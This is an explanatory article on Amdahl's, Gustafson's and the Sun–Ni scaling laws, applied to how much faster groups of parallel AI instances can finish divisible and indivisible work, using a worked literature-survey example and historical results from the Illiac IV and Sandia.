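# Amdahl's law, contention and coherency costs: the limits of adding parallel workers, including AI instances

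## What is measured when workers are added

Amdahl's law, Gustafson's law and the universal scalability law are formulas for how a group's performance changes as the group grows. They come from parallel computing, the use of several processors on one problem. Gene Amdahl published his argument in 1967, John Gustafson answered it in 1988, and Neil Gunther introduced the universal scalability law in 1993. Nothing in the formulas is specific to processors. Hamann and Reina (2021), in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, describe supercomputers, robot swarms and wireless sensor networks with one general model that includes the three laws as special cases. Here, a *worker* is anything that does part of a job, whether a processor, a person or a running copy of an AI model, and N is the number of workers.

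For AI, the question is what a hundred copies of a model can achieve if one copy can do a job. It arises because a trained model is easy to copy. A company pays for the training once, then pays only for the computing power to run each further copy. An *instance* is one running copy with its own current task, and an *agent* is an instance that acts over many steps with tools such as a file system or a search engine. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, who wrote in 2024 that the resources used to train a model "can be repurposed to run millions of instances of it".

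Later estimates are higher. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can build. They converted the shipments into chips and multiplied by the number of agents one chip can run at once. *Economic impact of AI*, a page from Epoch AI, the research institute where they work, gives the result as 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents on the most capable models. Running day and night, these would work as many hours a week as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Such figures are very uncertain. About a year earlier, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated 7 million for OpenAI alone, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

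All of these are counts of workers or hours. Li and Bye state that their comparison with employees covers only working hours and that the quality of the work varies. The amount of work finished in those hours depends on whether the jobs can be divided and how much is lost in dividing them.

### What copies of a model share

Instances of the same model have the same *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to any given text. They therefore start with the same skills and general knowledge. They usually have the same goal as well. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which an orchestrator (an instance that plans and delegates) divides a user's request among workers that all help complete it.

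AI instances do not automatically share *context*, which consists of the instructions, documents and earlier steps that an instance has in front of it. Each instance has its own *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, and what one instance has just read or decided is absent from the others until it is passed on. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes how each subordinate agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an isolated window. Often, only limited information is passed between instances. In the system of *SemaClaw* (2026), the orchestrator describes a task in ordinary language and the subordinate agent works from that description. If the orchestrator has spent an hour finding out why an obvious approach fails but leaves this out of the description, the subordinate agent has to find it out again.

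Software can narrow the gap by copying the context along with the weights. Lin and colleagues start each worker as a fork of the orchestrator's session, so it already has the earlier reasoning and decisions. No human team can do this, and Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, expects it to make automated researchers much easier to coordinate than people, who need years of education and then time to settle in. But the forked instances' contexts differ as soon as one of them opens a different document, and from then on each instance has to communicate its discoveries to the others.

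Similarity among workers also reduces the gain from adding them. Two identical factories make twice the goods of one, but two research teams that do the same research produce, in effect, one result. Trammell argues that more researchers speed up progress only so far as the research can be split into different useful tasks and put together again afterwards. Instances of one model have highly correlated biases, so they may tend to miss the same things; a hundred Einsteins, he suggests, might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. Some systems deliberately give every copy the same task. In the parallel mode of *EffGen* (2026), each agent answers the same task independently and the system combines the answers, which may improve the result but does not divide the work.

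Workers with separate contexts generally still use some *shared state*, which is information that several workers read and change, such as a plan, a code base or a database. *Context as a Resource* (2026) models a group of agents with identical weights as a set of separate message histories above one changeable workspace. Such a group needs a way to decide which history a new request goes to, what passes between histories, and how to reconcile changes that agents have made in private working copies. Reconciling changes can be difficult because two agents can each alter a program in their own copy and pass their own tests, and the merged program can still break if both changed the same named element.

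### A survey that takes 100 hours

The following example applies to all three laws. A client wants a literature survey that would take a single AI instance 100 hours. Planning the survey and merging the findings into one text take 10 of those hours, and one instance must do this part because the plan and the final text each have to be coherent. The other 90 hours are spent reading separate documents, which any number of instances can divide evenly among themselves.

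The numbers in this example are invented, but real systems divide work in a similar way. *Context Engineering 2.0* describes an Anthropic research system in which a lead agent makes a plan, subordinate agents may work in parallel, and the lead summarises interim results and decides what to do next. The survey in the example is simpler, with one round of reading and no decisions partway through.

Suppose now that a hundred instances each complete a survey for a different client. All the surveys are ready after 100 hours. The group has done a hundred times as much work as one instance could have done in that time, but each client has still waited the full 100 hours. If a client needs a survey by tomorrow, the instances have to divide it among themselves, and ten hours of the work can still be done by only one of them.

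The first arrangement raises *throughput*, the number of jobs finished per hour. The second lowers *latency*, the time from the start of a job to its end. A company that processes insurance claims overnight mostly wants throughput. Someone waiting for a fix to a broken program wants low latency, and doesn't benefit from other fixes being made at the same time.

### Speedup, relative capacity and efficiency

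Each aim has its own measure. *Speedup*, S(N), is the time one worker needs for a job divided by the time N workers need for the same job:

S(N) = T(1) / T(N)

*Relative capacity*, C(N), is the work that N workers finish per hour divided by the work that one finishes per hour:

C(N) = X(N) / X(1)

When each instance serves its own client, C(100) is 100, but the speedup of any single survey is 1. The two measures agree if the whole group does one survey at a time, with no gaps between surveys. The group then finishes 1/T(N) surveys an hour, against 1/T(1) for a single instance, and the ratio of these rates is the speedup. The measures differ when jobs overlap. While one instance plans a survey, the others can read for a different client, which raises capacity but doesn't shorten the first client's wait.

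The literature often uses "speedup" for both throughput and latency measures. Hamann and Reina define it by throughput and mention the latency version in a footnote, so a reader who sees a speedup of 50 has to check which one is meant. Relative capacity also assumes that there are enough jobs for all the workers. Hamann and Reina point out that a group can be short of workers or short of tasks. When it is short of tasks, additional workers only wait.

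*Efficiency* is speedup divided by the number of workers, S(N)/N. If one instance takes 100 hours to finish the survey and ten take 25, the speedup is 4 and the efficiency is 0.4. The ten instances use 250 instance-hours in total. Efficiency is an average over all the workers, so it may not show the effect of the last one added. If an eleventh instance joins and the survey then takes 26 hours, efficiency falls only from 0.40 to 0.35, even though the eleventh instance has made the group slower. *Retrograde scaling* is the range in which adding a worker lowers total output.

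*AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) gives realistic timings for a system that rates scientific papers. Interpreting the request and writing search queries takes 28 seconds, and scoring each paper takes about 25 seconds, with up to five papers scored at once. With a single paper there is nothing to divide, so the speedup is 1.0. With five papers the total time falls from 154.8 seconds to 53.3, a speedup of 2.9 and an efficiency of 0.58. With more papers the speedup rises to 4.3. These figures are calculated from the average length of each step and leave out queueing and the model provider's rate limits, so a working system would probably do somewhat worse.

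Relative capacity has to count finished jobs of equal quality. Engineers commonly measure throughput in *tokens* per second instead. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and produces, roughly a short word or part of one. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) compares two programs for running a small model, each with eight agents on small coding tasks. The new program delivered 1.57 times as many tokens per second as the old one, but its run took longer, 22.1 seconds against 19.4, because its agents generated 80% more tokens. Four of its eight results passed the checks, against five for the old program. A difference of one in eight tasks is too small to be meaningful, but the extra text did not produce more finished work. Tokens are more useful for planning. Lin and colleagues use the predicted number of tokens as a proxy for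 time, because a given model produces them at a fairly steady rate, and they accept that this leaves out time spent waiting for tools.

Operators of AI services often fix either response time or capacity and report the other. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at once while still meeting its targets for response time. Its main figure is the number of agents per megawatt.

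### One worker as the baseline

Both ratios use a single worker as the baseline, so a badly organised single worker makes any group look good. An instance that kept every document of the survey in one growing context would run out of room, and long before that it might work less accurately. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a simplified mathematical model of this effect. If one agent works through several separate branches in a single context, its loss of accuracy grows roughly with the square of the number of branches. If each branch gets a fresh context, the loss grows only in proportion to that number. With ten branches, the loss is about a hundred times that of one branch in the first case and ten times in the second. A single agent that clears its context between branches gets the same benefit, so the gain comes from handling context better rather than from adding agents.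 The 100 hours of the survey are therefore the time for a single instance that takes notes and starts each document with a fresh context.

Computer engineers have had a version of this dispute for decades, over whether N processors can be more than N times as fast as one. The objection is that one processor could in principle imitate N by doing their work in turn. Hamann and Reina reply that each added processor usually brings its own fast memory, so N of them together may hold a whole problem that one would have to fetch piece by piece from slower storage. An added AI instance similarly brings its own context window as well as more computation. If a hundred instances appear to do more than a hundred times the work of one, the first thing to check is how the single instance managed its context.

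The baseline can also be a different product. Lin and colleagues report that SquidAgent finished nine test tasks 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code on average, with 2.2 times the throughput. These figures can help someone choose between the two, but they don't measure S(N), which compares N workers with one worker of the same kind.

### The longest chain, and where time is lost

A job's *critical path* is the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. The job cannot take less time than its critical path, however many workers there are and however the work is divided. In the survey, the critical path runs from the plan through the reading to the merged text.

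*Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) analyses a small case in which three agents prepare a video, some code and some guidance for a student at the same time, and a fourth combines their output. The total time is that of the slowest of the three plus the time to combine. The slowest of three agents tends to take longer than a typical agent, and the difference grows with the spread of their times. Similarly, the average roll of one die is 3.5, while the average of the highest of three dice is 4.96. The survey leaves out this variation by assuming that the readers all finish together.

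The laws describe three sources of loss. Indivisible work is the part of a job that one worker must do alone, leaving the others with nothing to do on that job. Contention is the time workers spend waiting for something that only one can use at a time. Coherency cost is the time they spend exchanging updates to keep their copies of the shared state consistent.

As described, the survey has only the first loss, in its ten hours of planning and merging. It would also have contention if all the readers needed the same archive and could use it only one at a time. It would have a coherency cost if one reader found that half the documents used a key term in a different sense, and every other reader had to learn of this and adjust. *EffGen* gives a similar list for agents in practice: the longest subtask, the work of synchronising and combining results, and competition for one loaded model shared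 by many workers.

Lin and colleagues add a form of overhead that doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. They call it re-exploration, the repeated effort of workers who each reconstruct information the orchestrator already has. If every reader in the survey spends an hour working out what the client wants, the survey is ready one hour later, whether there are five readers or fifty. But the total bill rises by five hours with five readers and by fifty hours with fifty. Speedup barely reflects this difference, which matters to anyone who pays by the instance-hour.

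## Amdahl's law and the part of a task that cannot be divided

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a job when one worker must do part of it alone and all the workers share the rest equally. It leaves out contention and coherency costs. The literature survey, with 10 hours of planning and merging and 90 hours of reading, fits the law exactly. The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, who made the argument behind it in April 1967 at an American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) conference in Atlantic City.

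### The 1967 argument

In a memoir, *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2007), Amdahl recalled that IBM had asked him to compare two designs for a very fast computer. One was a single processor, made as fast as possible. The other was Daniel Slotnick's proposed Illiac IV, in which one control unit would send each instruction to many arithmetic units, which would all carry it out simultaneously on different data.

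Amdahl (1967) cited statistics showing that, for about ten years, 40% of the instructions in production runs had gone to "data management housekeeping", the work of organising and moving data for the main calculation. This work seemed to be inherently sequential, so adding arithmetic units would not speed it up. A special-purpose machine might halve the share to 20%, but Amdahl thought it highly improbable that it could be cut to a third of its original level, about 13%. Housekeeping alone would then limit any parallel machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate (dividing 1 by those two shares gives 5 and 7.5). He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing became faster by nearly the same factor.

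Amdahl expected further losses from irregularities in the problems being solved. Physicists who simulate an object divide it into a grid of points, and a machine like the Illiac IV works best when every point needs the same calculation. But real objects have irregular edges and uneven interiors, and some physical effects spread faster than others. He estimated that these irregularities would slow a parallel machine by a further factor of roughly 3 to 10.

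Amdahl's last argument was about cost. Two processors sharing a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one, because of the switches between them, but would deliver only about 1.8 times the performance, because they would sometimes need the same part of the memory at once. Under Grosch's law, a statistical rule of the time, performance grew with the square of cost, so twice the hardware in a single processor ought to give four times the performance. Amdahl admitted that the difficulty was knowing how to use the extra hardware.

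The published paper contains no equations, as the editors who reprinted it in 2007 noted. Amdahl remembered showing a formula during the talk and said nobody in the audience challenged it, although some thought he had assumed too little parallelism in the programs. Willis Ware printed the formula in a RAND report three years later and called it "Amdahl's law", according to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl A Personal Tribute* (2015), written by a colleague of Amdahl's. Amdahl never used the name at the time.

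The Illiac IV cost more and ran slower than planned. *Historical Perspective*, a history of parallel computers, gives its cost as $31 million by 1972, against an estimate of $8 million in 1966, although the builders completed only a quarter of the planned machine. It reached at best 15 million arithmetic operations per second. The prediction for the full machine was 1,000 million, a quarter of which is 250 million. These figures don't show how much of the shortfall came from sequential work, and Amdahl had heard that the machine was also very hard to debug.

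### Deriving the formula

Let p be the parallel fraction, the share of the single-worker time that workers can divide among themselves. The time for one worker then has two parts:

T(1) = (1 − p) × T(1) + p × T(1)

With N workers, the indivisible part takes as long as before. Each worker does one Nth of the other part:

T(N) = (1 − p) × T(1) + p × T(1) / N

Speedup is T(1) / T(N). Every term contains T(1), so it cancels:

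S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p) without reaching it. In the survey p is 0.9, so the limit is 1/0.1, or 10.

| Instances | Hours to finish | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 20 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 90 | 11 | 9.1 | 0.10 |
| 900 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

Going from 9 instances to 90 saves nine hours. Going from 90 to 900 saves 54 minutes, and adding any number beyond that could save only another six. Faster instances would help more, which illustrates Amdahl's conclusion about sequential speed. If the nine instances each worked twice as fast, they would finish in 10 hours, a time that no number of ordinary instances could quite reach.

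The formula also reproduces the forecast in HPCwire's account of the talk. Amdahl expected the operating system to take 25 to 45% of the Illiac IV's processor time, and 64 processors to give a speedup of between two and four. With those serial fractions and N = 64, the law gives speedups of 3.8 and 2.2. The speedup is much larger when p is higher. Amdahl's memoir includes a case with 256 arithmetic units and a program up to 99.44% parallel, for which the speedup would be about 105.

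Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by N gives another version of it:

S(N) = N / (1 + (1 − p)(N − 1))

*A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) writes Amdahl's law for N workers as N / (1 + σ(N − 1)), where σ is the serial fraction 1 − p. The numerator is the ideal speedup, and the denominator equals 1 for a single worker and grows by σ with each additional worker. Gunther also shows that the same curve describes workers queueing for one shared resource.

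### Making one part of a process faster

Nothing in the derivation requires the faster part to be faster because more workers share it. HPCwire describes Amdahl's formula as the standard engineering one for a process of fixed size that runs at two speeds. If a component takes a share f of the total time, and someone makes it k times as fast, the speedup of the whole process is:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

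Suppose a software project takes 100 days, with 50 spent on writing code and 50 on deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. A tool that writes code ten times as fast cuts the coding to 5 days and the project to 55, a speedup of 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the other 50 days would remain, so the project can be at most twice as fast.

Each improvement changes the components' shares of the total time. After the tenfold gain, coding takes 5 of the 55 days, so doubling its speed again would save two and a half days. If review takes 20 days, doubling its speed would save ten. For several components with different factors, the denominator of the formula becomes the sum f₁/k₁ + f₂/k₂ + .... A factor below 1 means that a component becomes slower. If the tool's code takes twice as long to review, those 20 days become 40, the project takes 75 days and the speedup is only 1.33.

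The share f must be a share of elapsed time, not effort. If the testers already work alongside the programmers, faster coding may shorten the project by less than the formula gives.

### Inferring the serial fraction from measurements

For a real job p is often unknown, but anyone who has measured a speedup can work backwards from it. Alan Karp and Horace Flatt introduced this method in 1990 in *Measuring parallel processor performance*. They illustrated it with results from Linpack, a standard test in which computers solve systems of equations, and from winners of the Gordon Bell Award, a prize for parallel computing. Let e be the serial fraction that would account for a measured speedup S on N workers. Amdahl's law then gives

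1/S = e + (1 − e)/N

and solving for e gives the Karp–Flatt metric:

e = (1/S − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

For the survey with nine instances and a speedup of 5, e is (0.200 − 0.111) / 0.889, or 0.1, as expected. The paper-rating system AgentR, with a speedup of 2.9 on five papers, has an e of 0.18, which matches the fraction of the single-worker time taken up by its opening 28 seconds. This agreement doesn't test the law, because the AgentR timings came from adding up the step lengths.

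The metric is most useful when calculated for several values of N. Suppose each instance after the first adds an hour to the group's work, because the lead instance has to brief it and check its notes while the others wait.

| Instances | Hours, no briefing | e, no briefing | Hours, with briefing | e, with briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 0.10 | 56 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 0.10 | 35.5 | 0.14 |
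| 8 | 21.3 | 0.10 | 28.3 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 15.6 | 0.10 | 30.6 | 0.26 |

Efficiency falls as instances are added, with or without the briefing, so it can't be used to detect the briefing's cost. The inferred serial fraction, e, can be used because it stays at 0.10 when the indivisible work is the only loss and rises when some cost grows with the group. In this example, e is already above 0.10 with two instances, well before going from 8 to 16 makes the survey slower. A rising e can also mean that the work is divided less equally as N grows.

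The cause is much harder to identify from a single measurement. Amdahl estimated a 1.8-fold gain from two processors, which corresponds to an e of 0.11, but he attributed that loss to memory conflicts. Someone who saw only the 0.11 might wrongly attribute it to indivisible work in the program.

### Why the law is an upper bound

The derivation assumes that the workers divide the parallel part equally, with no overhead and without waiting for one another. Amdahl described his formula as optimistic for this reason. For the Illiac IV, which he remembered as having 16 arithmetic units, the formula assumed that all of them were fully used whenever a program had any parallelism. But such a machine would need two steps for 17 additions, the same as for 32, so the speedup on those 17 would be 8.5 instead of 16.

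Something similar happens in the survey if the reading consists of 90 documents that take an hour each. With 45 instances, each reads two documents and the reading takes two hours. With 89 instances, it still takes two hours, because one has to read a second document while the others wait. The formula gives 11 hours for the whole survey in this case, but it actually takes 12.

Dividing work also has costs of its own. Wolfe (2015), in *Compilers and More*, lists the time needed to start parallel tasks, pass data between them and synchronise them. He argues that engineers should measure this overhead, V, separately. It isn't part of the indivisible work, because a single worker would not have to do it. Nor does it belong with the divisible work, because additional workers don't reduce it. With V as a separate term, the time becomes

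T(N) = (1 − p) × T(1) + p × T(1) / N + V

Two hours of overhead would raise the nine-instance survey from 20 hours to 22 and lower its speedup from 5 to 4.5. Amdahl's law assumes that V is zero, so we should expect a measured speedup to fall below the law's figure. Wolfe thinks the law is a poor model of performance because it ignores so many details, and that it should be used like a machine's peak performance, as a limit nobody can exceed.

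### Speedups above the bound

Wolfe also describes cases in which measured speedups do exceed the bound. In each of them, something changes besides the number of workers.

A single lucky search can beat the bound set by Amdahl's law, because the law holds only if the total amount of work stays the same, and a search can stop before most of the work is done. Suppose two people look for a telephone number in a directory, one starting at the front and the other in the middle. If the number is the first entry of the second half, the second person finds it immediately, and the pair may be thousands of times as fast as one person reading from the front. If it is in the first half, the second person contributes nothing. Over many searches the average speedup is two. A group of AI instances that tries different repairs for a faulty program and stops at the first success is also searching in this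 way, so its speedup on one fault is a poor guide to its speedup in general.

Memory is another, because each added processor brings its own fast memory, called a cache. Once each processor's portion of the data fits into its cache, fetching it can be ten or more times as fast as from main memory. The usual reply is that a fair baseline would be one processor with the same total amount of cache. Wolfe considers that comparison academic, since nobody could build a cache that large to run at the same speed. When the speedup exceeds the number of workers, the Karp–Flatt metric, e, is negative, which a real serial fraction cannot be. For example, e is −0.09 if two workers are 2.2 times as fast as one.

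Unequal workers also make it unclear which one to use as the baseline. Suppose a more advanced model, twice as fast, does the planning and merging in 5 hours while nine ordinary instances read for 10, so the survey takes 15 hours. Compared with one ordinary instance, the group is 6.7 times as fast, and with more readers it could approach 20 times, double the ceiling in the original example. But the advanced model working alone would need only 50 hours. Compared with that, the group is 3.3 times as fast and the ceiling is 10 again. Wolfe remarks that a marketing department would choose the slow worker as the baseline, since that gives the larger speedup. He would prefer to compare mixtures of fast and slow processors that use the same resources, such as chip area or money.

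### A better division can raise p

The objection that matters most in practice is that p depends on how a task is done, and people can find other ways to do it.

In the survey, the lead instance might spend half of its 10 hours turning the readers' notes into finished prose. If each reader instead writes up its own documents to an agreed outline, those 5 hours can be divided among the readers. The ceiling on speedup rises from 10 to 20, and nine instances finish in 15.6 hours instead of 20. The new method may well take more work in total, because the readers have to study the outline and some passages will overlap. Suppose this adds 10 hours, which the readers also share. The survey then takes 5 + 105/N hours, against 10 + 90/N by the old method. With two instances the old method is faster, taking 55 hours against 57.5. With three both methods take 40 hours, and with more than three the new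 one is faster. The method that takes the least work for a single worker can therefore be slower for a large group. Any speedup should still use the 100 hours of the best single-worker method as its baseline, or the additional work will count as a gain.

Amdahl thought that housekeeping would almost certainly remain above 13% of the work. Wolfe calls his estimates of sequential work much too conservative, and reports that programs now reach far larger speedups than Amdahl foresaw, partly because programmers have learned to write highly parallel programs. Machine design also changed. Amdahl recalled hearing that someone at Los Alamos had disproved his law with a group of linked computers. Each computer had its own connections for loading programs and data, so control and data movement, which he had counted as sequential in 1967, also ran in parallel.

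He did not dispute the result. He replied that the law merely described the Illiac IV, with its single control unit, and HPCwire reports that he never meant the argument to apply to separate computers running separate instructions. But the mathematics applies more broadly than that. The derivation does not involve control units, and it holds for any job with an indivisible part, including one that people do. The formula still held for the Los Alamos machine, which had a higher p and therefore a higher ceiling.

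In 1988, John Gustafson objected that people with more processors usually take on larger jobs, in which the indivisible part may be a smaller share. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* answers that Gustafson's serial percentage is a share of the parallel run's time, while Amdahl's is a share of the time a single worker would take, and that converting one into the other gives the same formula.

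Wolfe recommends retiring the law because so few modern systems have a fixed job, identical processors and negligible overhead. He still calls it a strict limit wherever its assumptions hold, and objects mainly to people applying it where they don't. The same caution applies to forecasts about AI. If a task is 90% divisible today, more instances can make the present method at most ten times as fast. The claim that they can never make the task more than ten times as fast also requires a reason to think that no better division exists. The critical path can supply part of that reason, since rearranging the same steps among more workers doesn't shorten it.

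## Gustafson's law and tasks that grow with the number of workers

Amdahl's law assumes that a job stays the same size however many workers share it. Gustafson's law covers jobs that grow with the number of workers, so that a larger group does more in the same time. John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, published it in 1988, after he and two colleagues had achieved speedups of about 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors.

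### The Sandia results

In the 1980s, many people doubted that highly parallel machines would be useful. In 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could make a practical program run more than 200 times as fast on a parallel machine as on one processor. Denning (1988), in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, points out that a speedup limit of 200 assumes that at least half a percent of any practical program is sequential.

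Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988), in *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, met the challenge with three simulations: a wave passing through a set of obstacles, an unstable flow of gas, and a beam bending under a load. They measured each one in two ways. First they divided a problem small enough for a single processor's memory among all 1,024 processors. Then they gave every processor a region as large as that whole problem.

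| Simulation | Speedup, fixed size | Speedup, scaled size | Estimated time for one processor, scaled size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 637 | 1,020 | 5 months |
| Gas flow | 519 | 1,009 | 3.6 years |
| Beam | 502 | 1,019 | about 20 years |

Even the fixed-size speedups beat Karp's limit. They fell short of 1,024 mainly because each processor had so little to do. The wave program covers a surface with a grid of points, and after each step every processor exchanges the values along the edges of its region with its four neighbours. In the fixed-size run, each processor had only 36 points, 20 of them on an edge. In the scaled run, each had 36,864 points, about 2% of them on an edge, and each step took about 3 seconds of computing and less than 4 milliseconds of communication.

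The scaled speedups are extrapolated, because no single processor had enough memory for the larger problems. The group measured how much time each processor spent on overhead and calculated how long one processor with enough memory would have taken. The extrapolation seems reasonable for the wave program, because a processor's speed hardly changed once its grid was larger than about 48 by 48 points.

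### Deriving scaled speedup

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) argued that only academic researchers run a problem of fixed size on different numbers of processors. Other users, he said, choose the level of detail so that the run finishes in the time they are willing to wait. He therefore held running time constant, and he credited the resulting formula to his colleague E. Barsis.

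Let s be the share of the group's elapsed time that goes on serial work. The time for N workers has two parts:

T(N) = s × T(N) + (1 − s) × T(N)

A single worker would take just as long over the serial part. The other part would take N times as long, because N workers were doing it simultaneously:

T(1) = s × T(N) + (1 − s) × N × T(N)

Dividing by T(N) gives the scaled speedup:

S(N) = s + (1 − s)N

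If s stays constant as the group grows, every added worker raises the speedup by 1 − s, so the speedup has no ceiling. With 1,024 processors and an s of 1%, the speedup is 1,014. Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 1% gives 91.

### Why the two laws agree

The results differ because Gustafson's s is the serial share of the time the group takes, whereas Amdahl's is the serial share of the time a single worker would take. The group takes much less time, so the same hours of serial work make up a larger share of it.

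In the survey, the 10 serial hours are a tenth of the time one instance needs, but half of the 20 hours that nine instances need. Amdahl's serial fraction is therefore 0.1, while s is 0.5.

Amdahl: S(9) = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/9) = 5

Gustafson: S(9) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 9 = 5

Anyone who put the 0.5 into Amdahl's formula would get 1.8. To convert a share measured on the group's run into Amdahl's serial fraction, divide the serial time by the time one worker would need:

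1 − p = s / (s + (1 − s)N)

For the nine instances this is 0.5/5, or 0.1.

Readers of Gustafson's article can easily make this mistake, because he gives s as 0.4 to 0.8% for the three Sandia programs and asks how they could be so fast when Amdahl's argument predicts otherwise. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 200 to 110 for those percentages, but they are shares of the parallel run's time, and the formula needs shares of the one-processor run's time. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* converts them to between 0.0004 and 0.0008%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of 1,020 to 1,016. Gustafson and his two co-authors make the same kind of conversion in their longer paper. The Sandia results are therefore consistent with Amdahl's law. They show that some useful programs have far less serial work than sceptics had assumed, and that its share can shrink further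 as the problem grows.

### Letting the survey grow

The laws give different forecasts for larger groups because Amdahl's law holds the size of the task constant, while Gustafson's law holds the running time constant. Suppose the client will wait 20 hours and wants as many documents read as possible. Planning and merging still take 10 hours, which leaves 10 for reading. Ninety instances can do 900 hours of reading in that time. A single instance would need 910 hours for the whole job, so the speedup is 910/20, or 45.5.

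| Instances | Original survey: hours | Original survey: speedup | 20-hour survey: hours of reading | 20-hour survey: speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| 90 | 11 | 9.1 | 900 | 45.5 |
| 900 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 9,000 | 450.5 |

Amdahl's formula gives the same 45.5 for the larger survey, in which serial work is only 10 of 910 hours. The speedup is still about half the number of instances, because all but one of them have nothing to do on this job for half of the 20 hours. The Sandia programs came much closer to the ideal because their s was below 1%, and making the problem larger would not by itself have given them speedups above 1,000.

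All this assumes that the serial work does not grow with the survey. Gustafson found that, as a first approximation, the time spent loading programs, passing through serial bottlenecks, and handling input and output did not grow with the size of the problem. The time needed to plan a survey may not grow either, but an instance will probably take longer to merge notes from ten times as many documents.

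Suppose planning takes 5 hours and merging takes 1 hour for every 18 hours of reading. The original survey still has 10 serial hours. But in 20 hours, 90 instances can now do only 225 hours of reading, because merging the results takes 12.5 hours. The speedup is 12.1 instead of 45.5. With 900 instances it is 14.2. Even though the job grows with the number of instances, the speedup can never exceed 14.5, because one instance can merge at most 270 hours' worth of reading in the 15 hours left after planning.

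A different method of merging might raise it again. The Sandia group had a similar problem with loading programs. Loading 512 processors one after another took 61 seconds, three times as long as the entire fixed-size wave run. When the group had each loaded processor pass copies to others, loading took 1.3 seconds. They collected the output by reversing the same pattern. In the survey, ten instances could each merge the notes from 90 hours of reading, and one could then combine their ten drafts. If each stage takes 5 hours, 90 instances finish the whole survey, including 900 hours of reading, in 25 hours, compared with 65 if one instance does all the merging.

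This works for adding up numbers because a partial sum contains everything the next stage needs, but a draft may leave out something that matters later. For example, two documents in different groups might contradict each other on a point that neither draft mentions. Denning describes a related difficulty in image processing, where processors first look for outlines in separate pieces of a picture and then join them across the pieces. The first stage keeps every processor busy, but in the second, processors whose pieces contain few features have little to do. He thought the Sandia results would clearly not extend to every scientific problem.

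### When memory limits growth

The large Sandia simulations were as big as the machine's memory allowed, and they didn't quite follow Gustafson's rule of constant time. When the group made the wave simulation's grid 32 times as fine in each direction, they kept the number of time steps the same. A finer grid needs shorter steps, so each step covered 1/32 as much of the wave's movement. Following the wave for as long as in the small simulation would have taken nearly five days instead of three and a half hours.

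Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable Problems and Memory-Bounded Speedup*, derived the speedup for jobs that grow until they fill the available memory. Each worker brings the same amount of memory, so N workers have N times as much. Let G(N) be the factor by which the divisible work grows when the job fills all of it. With p measured on the original job, the Sun–Ni law is

S(N) = ((1 − p) + p × G(N)) / ((1 − p) + p × G(N)/N)

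If G(N) is 1, the job hasn't grown and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. If G(N) is N, it becomes Gustafson's law. The group then takes as long to do the larger job as one worker took to do the original, so 1 − p takes the place of s.

Work can also grow faster than memory. In *The Memory-Bounded Speedup Model and Its Impacts in Computing*, Sun and Lu give the example of multiplying large tables of numbers. Doubling the length and width of the tables takes four times the memory but eight times the work, so G(N) is N to the power 1.5. With 16 processors and a serial fraction of 10%, the speedup is 15.6, against 14.5 under Gustafson's law and 6.4 under Amdahl's. The larger job takes 3.7 times as long on 16 processors as the original took on one.

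Sun and Ni assume that every processor can reach all the data. AI instances don't pool their memory like this. Ninety instances with context windows of 200,000 tokens don't give the merging instance a window of 18 million. If each hour of reading produces 2,000 tokens of notes, the notes from 90 hours just fit into a 200,000-token window, but those from 900 hours do not. If one instance has to merge all these notes at once, G(N) stops growing at about 1.1, and further instances can only shorten the job, as under Amdahl's law. The readers could write notes a tenth as long, which would leave out detail, or the merging instance could work through the notes in batches, which would add serial time.

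### Which cognitive jobs grow

Sun and Lu give weather forecasting as a typical job for Gustafson's law. A forecaster with a faster computer would rather run a more detailed simulation and publish a better forecast at the usual time than publish the same forecast earlier. Engineers call speedup on a growing job *weak scaling* and speedup on a fixed job *strong scaling*.

Many cognitive jobs can grow in the same way. A company looking for security flaws in its software can examine more of the code, or examine the same code more closely. A chemist can ask for a larger set of candidate molecules. In both cases the pieces of work are largely separate, and the user has a reason to want more of them.

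Other jobs have a fixed size. A programmer who needs one known fault repaired, or a lawyer who must know by Friday whether a clause is enforceable, wants one answer. More instances could check it more thoroughly, which may be worth paying for, but the extra checking doesn't produce it any sooner. Amdahl's law applies to these jobs. And if a client needs the survey in 8 hours, no number of instances can meet the deadline, because planning and merging alone take 10 hours.

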